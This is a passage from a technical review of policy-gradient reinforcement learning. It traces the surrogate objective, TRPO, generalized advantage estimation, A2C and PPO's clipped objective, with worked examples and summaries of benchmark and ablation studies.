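Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, started from an exact formula for the difference between two policies. With $d^\pi(s)$ the discounted number of visits to a state, as before,

$$J(\pi_{\text{new}}) = J(\pi_{\text{old}}) + \sum_s d^{\pi_{\text{new}}}(s) \sum_a \pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s)\, A^{\pi_{\text{old}}}(s,a).$$

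The proof uses the fact that an advantage is the expected value of $r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$, where $V$ is the old policy's value function. In the discounted sum of these terms along an episode of the new policy, the $V$ terms from consecutive steps cancel, leaving the new policy's return minus $V(s_0)$.

The formula needs the states that the new policy visits, and nobody has run the new policy yet. The *surrogate objective* uses the old policy's visits instead:

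$$L(\pi_{\text{new}}) = J(\pi_{\text{old}}) + \sum_s d^{\pi_{\text{old}}}(s) \sum_a \pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s)\, A^{\pi_{\text{old}}}(s,a).$$

The remaining obstacle is that the actions in the batch also came from the old policy. *Importance weighting* corrects for this by multiplying and dividing by the old probability:

$$\sum_a \pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s)\, A(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_{\text{old}}}\left[\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}\, A(s,a)\right].$$

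The fraction is the *probability ratio*. If the old policy stepped right half the time and the new one steps right 80% of the time, each recorded step right counts 1.6 times and each step left 0.4 times. These weights let the program evaluate any candidate policy on the old batch.

The surrogate accounts for the change in actions but ignores the change in visited states. It has the same value and gradient as $J$ at the old policy, but the two diverge as the policy moves. The five-cell corridor shows how quickly this happens. The old policy is the coin flip, with a return of 0.378, and the new policy steps right with probability $p$ in every cell.

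| $p$ | Surrogate | True return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.529 | 0.530 |
| 0.8 | 0.832 | 0.778 |
| 1.0 | 1.134 | 0.900 |

At $p = 0.6$ the surrogate is almost exact. At $p = 1$ it predicts a return that no policy can achieve, because it still counts the old policy's visits to cells 2 and 3 as chances to improve. These errors don't matter here because the surrogate still ranks the three policies correctly. Schulman and colleagues maximised the same kind of objective on seven simulated robot tasks, with no limit on how far the policy could change. The average score was below that of a random policy, mainly because of a very bad result on one task.

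For a language model, the size of the ignored term depends on whether an action is a whole answer or a single token. If it is a whole answer, the only state is the prompt, which the policy cannot influence, so the surrogate is exact. But the probability ratio is then a product over tokens and can be extreme. For example, if the new policy makes each of 100 tokens 5% more probable, the ratio is about 130. If an action is a single token, the ratios are much less extreme, but the states are partly written answers, and the policy affects how often those occur.

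### Conservative policy iteration

Kakade and Langford used the surrogate to fix a flaw in *policy iteration*, which switches to the action with the highest estimated value in each state. If the critic is imperfect, this switch can make the policy worse. With values scaled to lie between 0 and the largest reward $R$, performance can fall by up to $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the critic's largest error. For $\gamma = 0.99$ and an error of 1% of $R$, this bound is larger than the full range of values, so it guarantees nothing in that case.

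Their *conservative policy iteration* moves only part of the way:

$$\pi_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,\pi_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,\pi',$$

where $\pi'$ is the greedy policy. At each step the agent follows $\pi'$ with probability $\alpha$. Until it first does so, it visits the same states as before, so the surrogate is wrong only about actions taken after an earlier departure. Two departures have a probability of order $\alpha^2$, while the gain is of order $\alpha$, and for small enough $\alpha$ the gain wins.

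If $\mathbb{A}$ is the average advantage of $\pi'$ in the states the old policy visits, then choosing $\alpha = (1-\gamma)\mathbb{A}/4R$ guarantees an improvement of at least $\mathbb{A}^2/8R$. The steps are tiny. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $R = 1$ and $\mathbb{A} = 0.1$, the new policy follows the greedy policy $\pi'$ 0.025% of the time, and the guaranteed gain is 0.00125.

Mixtures are also awkward for neural networks, because a mixture of two networks is not a network of the same kind, so the program would have to keep every earlier policy. According to *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025), versions of the method with function approximation were still not guaranteed to improve the policy at every step.

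### A lower bound for any policy

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended the guarantee from mixtures to arbitrary policies:

$$J(\pi_{\text{new}}) \ge L(\pi_{\text{new}}) - C \max_s D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{new}}(\cdot \mid s)\big), \qquad C = \frac{4\epsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest absolute advantage of any action in any state.

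The proof generalises the argument about departures. Suppose the two policies' action probabilities differ by at most $\alpha$ in *total variation*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. Then both policies can be run on shared random numbers so that they choose different actions with probability at most $\alpha$ at each step. The chance that their actions differ before step $t$ is at most $1-(1-\alpha)^t$. The surrogate's error at that step is at most $4\epsilon\alpha$ times this chance, and the discounted sum of the errors over all steps is at most $C\alpha^2$. The bound follows because squared total variation never exceeds the KL divergence.

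The right-hand side equals $J$ at the old policy, so any new policy that raises the right-hand side also raises $J$. An algorithm that knew the advantages exactly and maximised the right-hand side at each update would never lower $J$.

The penalty is far too strong for practical use. For $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = 1$,

$$C = \frac{4 \times 1 \times 0.99}{0.01^2} = 39{,}600,$$

so a change of 0.01 nats in one state costs 396. There are at most 100 discounted visits in total, and for a divergence of $D$ the surrogate can rise by no more than about $141\sqrt{D}$. The difference $141\sqrt{D} - 39{,}600\,D$ is largest at about $D = 3 \times 10^{-6}$ and turns negative above $1.3 \times 10^{-5}$. Even in this best case, the guarantee supports moving a coin-flip policy from 50% to about 50.13%.

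Later work tightened the bound, but not enough to change this. *Simple Policy Optimization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a 2017 version that uses the average total variation over visited states instead of the maximum over all states. This version still contains the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$.

### The TRPO algorithm

*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (TRPO) keeps the surrogate but replaces the penalty with a limit:

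$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}\, \hat A(s,a)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_s\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{old}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)\big] \le \delta,$$

where $\hat A$ is an estimated advantage. A smaller penalty coefficient would also permit larger steps, but Schulman and colleagues found it hard to choose one that worked reliably. The limit applies to the average divergence over sampled states, because a separate constraint for every state would be impractical. Their robot experiments used $\delta = 0.01$, about 3,000 times the best-case divergence in the calculation above. For a coin-flip policy this permits a move from 50% to 57%.

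The theorem does not apply to the algorithm, because the algorithm takes larger steps than the theorem permits, uses an average where the proof uses a maximum, and relies on estimated advantages. The evidence that the algorithm reliably improves the policy is experimental.

Each update begins with a batch of episodes from the current policy. The program computes the gradient $g$ of the surrogate and approximates the divergence by the quadratic $\tfrac12 \Delta\theta^\top F \Delta\theta$. Maximising a linear function under a quadratic limit gives the direction $x = F^{-1}g$, which is the natural gradient, and the step length

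$$\beta = \sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{x^\top F x}}.$$

Computing $F^{-1}$ directly is impractical. TRPO's Atari policy had 33,500 parameters, so $F$ would have had more than a billion entries. The *conjugate gradient* method solves $Fx = g$ approximately using only products of $F$ with vectors, which a neural-network library can compute without storing $F$. Ten iterations were enough, and estimating $F$ on a tenth of the batch kept the extra computation to about that of one more gradient.

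A *line search* then checks the proposed step against the real surrogate and the real divergence, and shrinks it until the surrogate improves and the divergence is within the limit. This is necessary because the quadratic formula can underestimate the divergence. For the two-action policy at $\theta = 6$, with $\delta = 0.01$, the formula permits a step of 2.85 in either direction, but a step down by that amount has a true divergence of 0.032 nats, more than three times the limit. Halving the step reduces the divergence to 0.004 nats. Schulman and colleagues report that without the line search the algorithm occasionally took steps that ruined the policy.

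The limit applies to each update separately, so a trust region does not keep the policy near its starting point. Ten full-size updates in the same direction take the coin-flip policy to 98%. Methods for language models add a separate penalty for moving away from a fixed reference policy. When the reward is learned, the bound guarantees steady improvement only in that proxy, not in the true reward.

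### What TRPO achieved

Schulman and colleagues trained three simulated robots to swim, hop and walk, using policies of 364 to 8,206 parameters and five runs per method. TRPO solved all three tasks. The most informative comparison is with the natural gradient, which uses the same direction but sets the step length with a fixed coefficient. With the best of several coefficients spaced by factors of three, the natural gradient did well on the swimmer and on balancing a pole on a cart, but never produced a hopping or walking gait that moved forward. Two methods that use no gradients did poorly on the larger problems. Limiting the maximum divergence was feasible only on the pole task, where learning was somewhat slower than when limiting the average, so there is little direct evidence of how much performance is lost by using the average instead.

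TRPO's results on seven Atari games were mixed. Training from screen images took about 30 hours per game on a 16-core computer. The standard version of TRPO outscored deep Q-learning, a value-based method, on four games, including Enduro (535 to 470), but scored far lower on Breakout (10.8 to 168). A method that combined tree search with supervised learning beat it on all seven. Each TRPO score came from a single run, and scores varied a lot between runs, so the narrower wins are weak evidence that TRPO was better.

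A second version, called *vine*, restarts the simulator from selected states and tries several actions from each. This gives much better advantage estimates for the same number of measured action values, but needs many more simulator calls. It raised the score on Q\*bert from 1,974 to 7,733 but lowered the scores on four other games. Vine depends on returning to an exact earlier state, which a physical robot cannot do, but a language model can continue the same partial answer any number of times.

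### Generalized advantage estimation

A trust region limits the damage from a poor direction but does not improve the direction itself, which depends on the advantage estimates. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, blended noisy sampled returns with the critic's biased one-step estimates, using one adjustable number, $\lambda$, between 0 and 1. Write $\delta_t$ for the one-step estimate $r_t + \gamma \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t)$, which is the critic's surprise at step $t$ (unrelated to the limit $\delta$ in TRPO). *Generalized advantage estimation* (GAE) then uses

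$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \cdots$$

This is a weighted average of one-step, two-step and longer estimates, with weights that shrink by a factor of $\lambda$ for each extra step. At $\lambda = 0$ only the one-step estimate remains. At $\lambda = 1$ the intermediate values cancel and leave the return minus $\hat V(s_t)$, which gives an unbiased gradient however inaccurate the critic is.

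The question about Australia's capital can serve as an example again, with $\gamma = 1$ and an answer written in three steps. The critic correctly values the prompt at 0.6. The model writes "Sydney", which the critic values at 0.5, although the true value is 0.05. One time in twenty, the model then corrects itself, the critic raises its value to 0.9, and the finished answer scores 1. The three surprises are then −0.1, +0.4 and +0.1. Otherwise, the critic lowers its value to 0.1 and the answer scores 0, so the surprises are −0.1, −0.4 and −0.1. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the estimated advantage of "Sydney" when the model corrects itself is $-0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.125$, while the true advantage is −0.55.

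| $\lambda$ | Estimate if corrected | Estimate if not | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | −0.325 | −0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0.95 | 0.37 | −0.57 | −0.52 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.40 | −0.60 | −0.55 | 0.22 |

Setting $\lambda = 0$ removes the noise but leaves every estimate with the same large error. At $\lambda = 1$ the average is exact, but one sample in twenty rewards the model for writing "Sydney", and this noise grows in longer episodes because every later action adds to it.

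The discount factor $\gamma$ also reduces noise by giving less weight to distant rewards, but when the goal is the undiscounted return, it biases the estimate even if the critic is perfect. A $\lambda$ below 1 causes bias only where the critic is wrong. This may be why the best values of $\lambda$ in the experiments were lower than the best values of $\gamma$. For a simulated 3D two-legged robot, the best values were 0.96 to 0.99 for $\lambda$ and 0.99 to 0.995 for $\gamma$. The robot learned a fast, stable run from 1,000 batches of 50,000 steps, equivalent to 5.8 days of real time. Schulman and colleagues found that $\lambda = 0$ was too biased to work well. When the robot had to stand up from lying on its back, $\lambda$ values of 0.96 and 1 worked about equally well.

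The experiments used TRPO to update the policy, then updated the critic. The order mattered because a critic already fitted perfectly to the new batch would have no prediction errors, and the estimated gradient would be zero.

When a long answer receives only one score, at the end, training depends heavily on the critic. With $\gamma = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, the temporal-difference error at the last token has a weight of about 0.006 in the advantage estimate for a token 100 places earlier. The updates for early tokens therefore reflect the final score mainly through the critic's values, and only if those values are accurate.

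### A2C

*Advantage actor-critic* (A2C) is a simpler method without a trust region, and later papers often use it for comparison. It descends from the algorithm in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Badia and colleagues, 2016), which ran many copies of the agent in parallel, each updating the shared parameters independently. That version beat the best previous Atari results in half the training time, using one multi-core processor and no GPU. A2C waits until every copy has finished a short stretch of experience, then makes one update averaged over all of them. It estimates advantages from the rewards in that stretch plus the critic's value of the state where the stretch ends. OpenAI found that its synchronous version performed better than its asynchronous ones and saw no evidence that the noise from uncoordinated updates helped. A2C takes little compute and is easy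 to program, but only its step size limits how far an update moves the policy. TRPO limits that change directly but needs the conjugate-gradient method to do so. PPO later replaced TRPO's constraint with a modified surrogate that ordinary gradient ascent can optimise.

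## 2017 to 2020: PPO's clipped objective and the tests of what it contributes

Schulman and colleagues designed PPO to be about as reliable as TRPO but simpler, and to take many small steps on each batch of experience instead of one. They also wanted it, unlike TRPO, to be compatible with sharing parameters between the policy and the critic, and with random noise in the network, such as dropout.

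### The clipped objective

PPO starts from TRPO's surrogate, the probability ratio times the estimated advantage. Let $\rho_t(\theta)$ be the ratio for the action taken at step $t$. The clipped objective is

$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t(\theta)\,\hat A_t,\ \ \text{clip}(\rho_t(\theta),\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big].$$

The clip function leaves a ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$ alone and replaces any other ratio with the nearer end of that interval. The usual $\epsilon$ is 0.2 (it has nothing to do with the $\epsilon$ in TRPO's bound), so the interval runs from 0.8 to 1.2. Inside it the two terms are equal and clipping has no effect. Outside it there are four cases:

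| Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Minimum | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | none |
| +1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | raises the action's probability |
| −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | none |
| −1 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −1.5 | lowers the action's probability |

When a good action has already become 50% more likely than under the old policy, the objective clips the probability ratio at 1.2, and the sample contributes no gradient. The same happens when a bad action has already become half as likely. If a good action has become less likely or a bad action more likely, perhaps because of updates on other samples, the minimum selects the unclipped term, and the sample's full gradient works to reverse the change.

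Without the minimum, those two cases would also have no gradient, so those samples could not help correct a probability that had moved in the wrong direction. In *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, Wang, He and colleagues (2019) tested this version on simulated robots, and it failed on every task.

The minimum also makes the objective pessimistic, because it caps the gains that the surrogate predicts but counts the predicted losses in full. The clipped objective is therefore a lower bound on the surrogate, though not on the return. In the five-cell corridor, with the coin flip as the old policy, the clipped objective rises to 0.529 when the probability of stepping right reaches 0.6 and stays there at higher probabilities, while the plain surrogate keeps rising to 1.134.

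### The full algorithm

PPO repeats four steps:

1. Several copies of the agent run the old policy in parallel, each for a fixed number of time steps.
2. The program estimates an advantage for every step with generalized advantage estimation.
3. The program splits the batch into random minibatches and takes one gradient step on each. It goes through the whole batch several times, and each pass is an *epoch*.
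4. The updated policy becomes the old policy, and the program discards the batch.

For the robot tasks, Schulman and colleagues used batches of 2,048 time steps, minibatches of 64 and 10 epochs, which makes 320 gradient steps per batch, compared with one for A2C. They were more cautious on Atari, where they ran eight copies of the game for 128 steps each and used minibatches of 256 and three epochs, or 12 gradient steps per batch. They also started $\epsilon$ at 0.1 for Atari and reduced it to zero during training.

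If the policy and the critic share parameters, one objective has to train both:

$$\mathbb{E}_t\Big[L^{\text{CLIP}}_t(\theta) - c_1\big(V_\theta(s_t) - V_t^{\text{target}}\big)^2 + c_2\, S[\pi_\theta](s_t)\Big].$$

The second term is the critic's squared error, and the third is an entropy bonus. The Atari experiments used $c_1 = 1$ and $c_2 = 0.01$. The robot experiments used separate networks and no entropy bonus.

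Schulman and colleagues also described a variant that replaces clipping with a penalty equal to $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the old policy to the new one. After each batch, the algorithm doubles $\beta$ if the divergence was more than 1.5 times a chosen target, and halves it if the divergence was less than the target divided by 1.5.

### The first benchmark results

Schulman and colleagues compared these objectives on seven simulated robot tasks, with one million time steps per run and three random seeds per task. They rescaled the scores on each task so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result scored 1, then averaged over all 21 runs.

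| Objective | Settings tried | Average scores |
|---|---|---|
| No clipping or penalty | – | −0.39 |
| Clipping | $\epsilon$ = 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.76, 0.82, 0.70 |
| Adaptive KL penalty | target = 0.003, 0.01, 0.03 | 0.68, 0.74, 0.71 |
| Fixed KL penalty | $\beta$ = 0.3, 1, 3, 10 | 0.62, 0.71, 0.72, 0.69 |

Taking 320 steps per batch clearly required some limit on how much the policy changed. The evidence that clipping works better than a penalty is weaker. The best clipping score was 0.08 higher than the best adaptive-penalty score, less than the 0.12 between the best and worst settings of $\epsilon$, and the table has no error bars. Clipping still became the default, and "PPO" alone now usually means the clipped version.

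With $\epsilon = 0.2$, PPO also beat TRPO, A2C and other methods on almost all the robot tasks. The results were closer on 49 Atari games, with three runs each, where the main competitor was ACER, a more complicated actor-critic method that stores and reuses old experience. By average reward over all of training, PPO won 30 games, ACER 18 and A2C 1. By average reward over the last 100 episodes, ACER won 28, PPO 19 and A2C 1, with one tie. So PPO tended to learn faster, while ACER tended to reach higher final scores. The margins were huge on some games. PPO scored 9,929 on Kangaroo to ACER's 50, and ACER scored 37,802 on Gopher to PPO's 2,933.

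PPO needs relatively little computation, which probably helped its adoption as much as its scores did. Wang and colleagues later compared PPO with SAC and TD3, two methods that learn from a large store of past experience. On a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah, SAC reached an average score of 9,987 late in training and PPO reached 4,600. But training for a million time steps took 24 minutes with PPO and its variants, about three hours with SAC and four with TD3.

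### Ratios outside the interval

At the start of each batch, the current and old policies are identical, so every ratio is exactly 1 and clipping affects no sample. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) point out in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* that the first gradient step is therefore the same as a step on the unclipped surrogate. Its length depends on the learning rate and how steep the surrogate is, not on $\epsilon$.

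Suppose the first step moves the parameter of the earlier two-action policy from 0 to 2. The better action's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.88, a ratio of 1.76. Clipping sets the gradient for samples of that action to zero, which stops them from raising the ratio further but does not bring it back to 1.2. Xie and colleagues identify this missing corrective gradient as the basic flaw of clipping.

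The ratio does not necessarily stop at 1.76 either. The program averages the gradient over a minibatch and all samples share one network, so samples that still contribute a gradient can change the ratios of those whose gradient clipping has removed. Wang and colleagues proved that if the batch gradient points in a direction that would improve an out-of-range sample's unclipped term, any small enough step pushes its ratio further out. In a count over a million samples, this condition held for 25% to 45%, depending on the task. The optimiser's momentum, which carries earlier gradients forward, can have the same effect. *Mirror Descent Policy Optimization* (2020) likewise concludes that clipping makes ratios less likely to leave the interval but does not prevent it.

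In Wang and colleagues' experiments with $\epsilon = 0.2$, the largest ratio exceeded 4 on nearly every task. On Hopper, Reacher and Walker2d, more than 30% of the ratios were outside the interval.

A probability ratio inside the clipping interval does not guarantee a small KL divergence. Suppose three actions have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the batch contains only the first. A new policy with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4999 and 0.0001 leaves the sampled action's ratio at exactly 1, but its divergence from the old policy is about 1.8 nats, or 180 times the limit in the original TRPO experiments. As the last probability approaches zero, the divergence grows without bound. Wang and colleagues proved that this can happen with any policy over three or more actions, and with the Gaussian policies that are standard for robots.

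Xie and colleagues consider this an extreme case, since a real batch contains many samples. The ratio's distance from 1, averaged over the old policy's actions, is exactly twice the total variation between the two policies. If every ratio stayed between 0.8 and 1.2, the total variation could not exceed 0.1 and clipping would enforce a trust region in total variation, but in practice some ratios leave that range.

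Training can remain stable even when probability ratios exceed the clipping limit. Engstrom and colleagues compared well-tuned runs of PPO and TRPO on Humanoid, a simulated human-like robot. PPO's largest ratios consistently exceeded $1+\epsilon$, but its average KL divergence per update stayed within about the range that TRPO enforces explicitly. They suspect that PPO is sensitive to the learning rate and momentum because the optimiser, more than the objective, determines how far each update goes.

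### Nine details in the code

Engstrom and colleagues also compared the published description of PPO with OpenAI's code and found nine additions that the paper omits or barely mentions:

- The code clips the critic's loss around its previous predictions, much as it clips the policy's objective.
- It divides rewards by a running estimate of the standard deviation of the discounted return.
- It sets the initial weights with an orthogonal scheme that scales each layer differently.
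- On some tasks it lowers the learning rate during training.
- It cuts off rewards outside a fixed range, usually −5 to 5 or −10 to 10.
- It rescales the agent's observations to have mean 0 and variance 1.
- It also cuts off extreme observations.
- The networks use the hyperbolic tangent as their activation function.
- The code scales down any gradient whose overall length exceeds 0.5.

Most of these could be added to any policy-gradient method, not just PPO. Engstrom and colleagues had enough computing power to test all 16 combinations of the first four, training agents on Humanoid and Walker2d (a two-legged walker) with a range of learning rates and five seeds each. Reward scaling, the initial weights and the falling learning rate each had a large effect, and PPO needed all three to reach its best scores.

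They then separated the effects of the implementation details from those of the algorithm by training PPO without the details, TRPO with them, and PPO with them but without clipping. Each average covers at least 80 agents.

| Method | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without the details | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO with the details | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
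| PPO without clipping | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

Standard PPO scores far higher than standard TRPO on all three tasks (first and third rows), but the two differ in both the algorithm and the details. When neither method uses the details, TRPO is slightly ahead on Walker2d and PPO is ahead by about 100 points or less on the other two. When both use them, PPO leads on Walker2d, the two are nearly level on Hopper, and TRPO leads on Humanoid by 224 points. Adding the details raises PPO's scores by 132 to 557 points and TRPO's by 259 to 444.

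Engstrom and colleagues conclude that most of PPO's advantage over TRPO came from the details, and the table supports this. Their claim that the choice of algorithm makes no significant difference is too strong, because TRPO leads by 224 points on Humanoid, more than the 132 points that the details add to PPO there. The Humanoid scores are also low. PPO averaged about 6,600 on a Humanoid task late in Wang and colleagues' runs of 20 million time steps, so the Humanoid column probably compares early learning rather than final ability.

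Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) studied the same question on a much larger scale in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*. They built one program with more than 50 adjustable choices and used it to train over 250,000 agents on five robot tasks. Because many choices interact, they varied related ones together at random and looked at which values were common among the best agents.

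The starting policy strongly affected performance, although papers rarely mention it. Shrinking the weights of the policy's last layer, so that its first actions hardly depend on its observations, raised the score on Humanoid by 66%. Andrychowicz and colleagues recommend making these weights 100 times smaller. Rescaling observations was crucial on every task except Hopper. Rescaling the critic's targets was essential on two tasks but harmful on Walker2d, and they could not establish why. Clipping the critic's loss, the first detail on Engstrom and colleagues' list, lowered performance at every threshold Andrychowicz and colleagues tried.

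As a result, two programs called PPO may not be equivalent. *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (2025) tested five popular versions on 56 environments. Three of them reached superhuman scores in half of their trials, and the other two did so in fewer than 15%. If an experiment compares a new method with only one version of PPO, the result may therefore depend on how well that version was coded.

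### Whether PPO needs the clip

Engstrom and colleagues' test of PPO without clipping is the most direct challenge to clipping's importance. Unclipped PPO did about as well on Humanoid, slightly worse on Hopper, and 13% worse on Walker2d, where the confidence intervals do not overlap. It also beat the version that had clipping but none of the implementation details. However, the unclipped surrogate scored −0.39 in the original PPO experiments, and when Wang and colleagues removed clipping or widened $\epsilon$ to 0.6, training failed on all their tasks.

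The learning rates probably explain the difference. Engstrom and colleagues searched for the best settings of each method separately, and the best policy learning rates without clipping were 5 to 7.5 times smaller than PPO's. On Humanoid, the rate was 0.00002 without clipping and 0.00015 with it. The original experiment removed the clip but kept PPO's usual rate of 0.0003, and Wang and colleagues apparently did the same. Small steps keep the ratios near 1 without clipping. With larger steps, something else has to limit how far 320 updates on the same data move the policy.

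The unclipped version also had an advantage because its search could choose among combinations of the implementation details, while PPO used the standard combination. So the result shows that careful tuning can largely replace clipping on these tasks. Clipping still has an effect, since the largest ratios and divergences in Wang and colleagues' measurements were much bigger without it.

Andrychowicz and colleagues' results also favour limiting in some way how far the policy moves from the one that collected the data. They compared PPO's objective with five others, and PPO's did best on four of the five tasks and close to best on the fifth. When they chose the best settings for each objective, PPO's still did best on the two hardest tasks. The plain policy gradient and V-trace, which corrects for old data by importance weighting, did worst on every task, and they are the only two of the six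 objectives without such a limit. Adding a KL penalty to PPO's objective brought no significant gain except on HalfCheetah, where the gain hardly depended on the divergence the penalty was meant to enforce.

In *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO*, Sun, Kurin and colleagues (2022) replaced clipping with another method, early stopping. They maximised the unclipped surrogate for several epochs, but stopped early if a measure of how far the policy had moved became too large. This method significantly outperformed PPO on many robot tasks. Many PPO implementations also stop early when the KL divergence grows too large.

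Other researchers kept the clip and repaired it. Wang and colleagues' *Truly PPO* makes two changes. It uses the KL divergence instead of the ratio to decide when the policy has moved too far, and beyond that point it applies a penalty that pulls the policy back. Inside the limit, the objective is the ordinary surrogate. Average late scores rose from 3,276 to 4,085 on Walker2d and from 2,849 to 3,264 on Hopper, but only from 6,620 to 6,857 on Humanoid, and on Swimmer they fell from 100 to 94. Xie and colleagues replace clipping with a smooth penalty,

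$$\rho_t\,\hat A_t - \frac{|\hat A_t|}{2\epsilon}\,(\rho_t - 1)^2.$$

This expression is largest at a ratio of $1+\epsilon$ for a good action and $1-\epsilon$ for a bad one. If a sample's ratio overshoots, the gradient therefore pushes it back towards the interval. Xie and colleagues report better results than PPO's, especially with large networks.

Comparisons like these depend on how well the researchers tuned ordinary PPO. In *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization*, Tan, Toledo and colleagues (2024) used 2,400 training runs per task to tune PPO before testing their change, which multiplies the total change PPO makes to the policy from each batch by an adjustable factor. The best factors improved performance by 5% to 10% on two groups of tasks and not at all on a third. This is a more believable estimate of how much PPO can still improve than the large gains over default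 settings, though it covers only one kind of change.

### Clipping and KL penalties on harder tasks

Most of the evidence so far comes from a few simulated-robot benchmarks. Hsu, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2020), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization*, built simple tasks to show problems that may not appear in these benchmarks.

One task has a single state and 100 actions. Half the actions give no reward, nearly all the others give about 0.5, and one gives 1. PPO with clipping settled on actions worth 0.5 in about half of the runs. If all 100 actions are equally likely, a batch of 64 draws misses the best one about half the time. When that happens, the mediocre actions look good by comparison, and PPO raises their probabilities by up to about 20%. The best action becomes less likely, so the next batch is more likely to miss it. With a learning rate 100 times lower,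 15% of the runs still got stuck. A version of PPO with a KL penalty, measured from the new policy to the old one, found the best action in all 20 runs.

Limiting the probability ratio also affects rare and common actions differently. At $\epsilon = 0.2$, an action with a probability of 1% loses its upward gradient once it reaches 1.2%, while one at 50% keeps it until 60%. An action at 90% can't reach a ratio of 1.2, so clipping never stops it from rising. Wang and colleagues argue that this difference makes policies less random and more likely to get stuck near a bad starting point. Their KL-based versions of PPO kept noticeably higher entropy on all tasks.

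In a second task, each action is a number. Actions between −1 and −0.8 earn good rewards, and the reward for any other action is pure noise. PPO with a Gaussian policy quickly found the good region and narrowed its distribution around it, but at about the tenth batch it began to drift away and did not recover. When a Gaussian is narrow, one action far from the centre produces a very large gradient. Clipping does not limit the size of a single step, so one update can move the policy into the noisy region. The standard robot benchmarks don't reveal this problem because they restrict actions to a sensible range and their rewards change smoothly. PPO did better on the task with a KL penalty, or with a Beta distribution, which has fixed end points. Beta policies also doubled PPO's score on Humanoid.

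These toy problems show that clipping can fail where a penalty succeeds, but they do not establish which is better in general. On Wang and colleagues' six robot tasks, the adaptive KL version scored higher than clipped PPO on three and lower on three. It did worst by far on Humanoid, where it scored 3,612 against clipped PPO's 6,620. Andrychowicz and colleagues' large experiment cannot settle the question because it did not include KL-penalised PPO as a separate method.

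Colletti and Holzinger (2026) show in *KLip-PPO* that clipping has exactly the same gradient as a KL penalty whose coefficient varies from sample to sample. The coefficient is zero for every sample that clipping leaves active and $-\rho_t \hat A_t$ for the others, which exactly cancels their gradient. Training curves for the two forms were indistinguishable on five robot tasks. The equivalence is almost true by construction, and for good actions the coefficient is negative, the opposite of an ordinary penalty. But it does describe clipping precisely. Clipping doesn't restrain samples inside the interval, and beyond it, clipping cancels a sample's own gradient but adds nothing to bring the sample back.

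### Reusing a batch

PPO's repeated use of each batch may explain some of its success that clipping does not. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that making several passes over the data was crucial for learning from limited experience. The original code computes advantages once per batch, so they become outdated as the policy and critic change. In the group's experiments, recomputing them before every pass worked best.

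Döring, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO*, build their theory on this reuse and set aside the connection with TRPO. In their account, each batch begins with one correct policy-gradient step, like A2C's, followed by steps that become less and less accurate. They proved that the error in the gradient is at most a constant $R$ times the distance between the current parameters and the old ones. For $C$ batches with $K$ steps each and a small enough learning rate $\eta$, they then bound the smallest squared gradient of $J$ reached during training by

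$$\frac{2\Delta_0}{\eta C K} + \frac{1}{6}\,\eta^2 (K-1)(2K-1)\,R^2 G^2,$$

where $\Delta_0$ is the initial distance from the best return and $G$ limits the size of the gradients that PPO uses. With $K = 1$, the second term vanishes and the formula reduces to the usual result for gradient ascent. More steps per batch shrink the first term at no cost in new experience, but the second term grows roughly with $K^2$. Reuse therefore pays when the learning rate is small, because the second term contains $\eta^2$. This version of the theorem assumes exact gradients, and the analysis uses a simpler clipping rule that ignores the sign of the advantage. Döring and colleagues also proved a result for sampled gradients, but they still describe PPO's practical advantages as hard to identify.

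In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) compared the gradients that PPO and TRPO estimate from about 2,000 steps of experience with a far more accurate estimate from ten million steps. The two were often only weakly aligned, especially late in training and on Humanoid, and occasionally pointed in unrelated or opposite directions. The critic fitted its training targets well, but its predictions missed the actual returns by about 50%. Using the critic as a baseline still helped, since agents trained without any baseline scored almost ten times lower.

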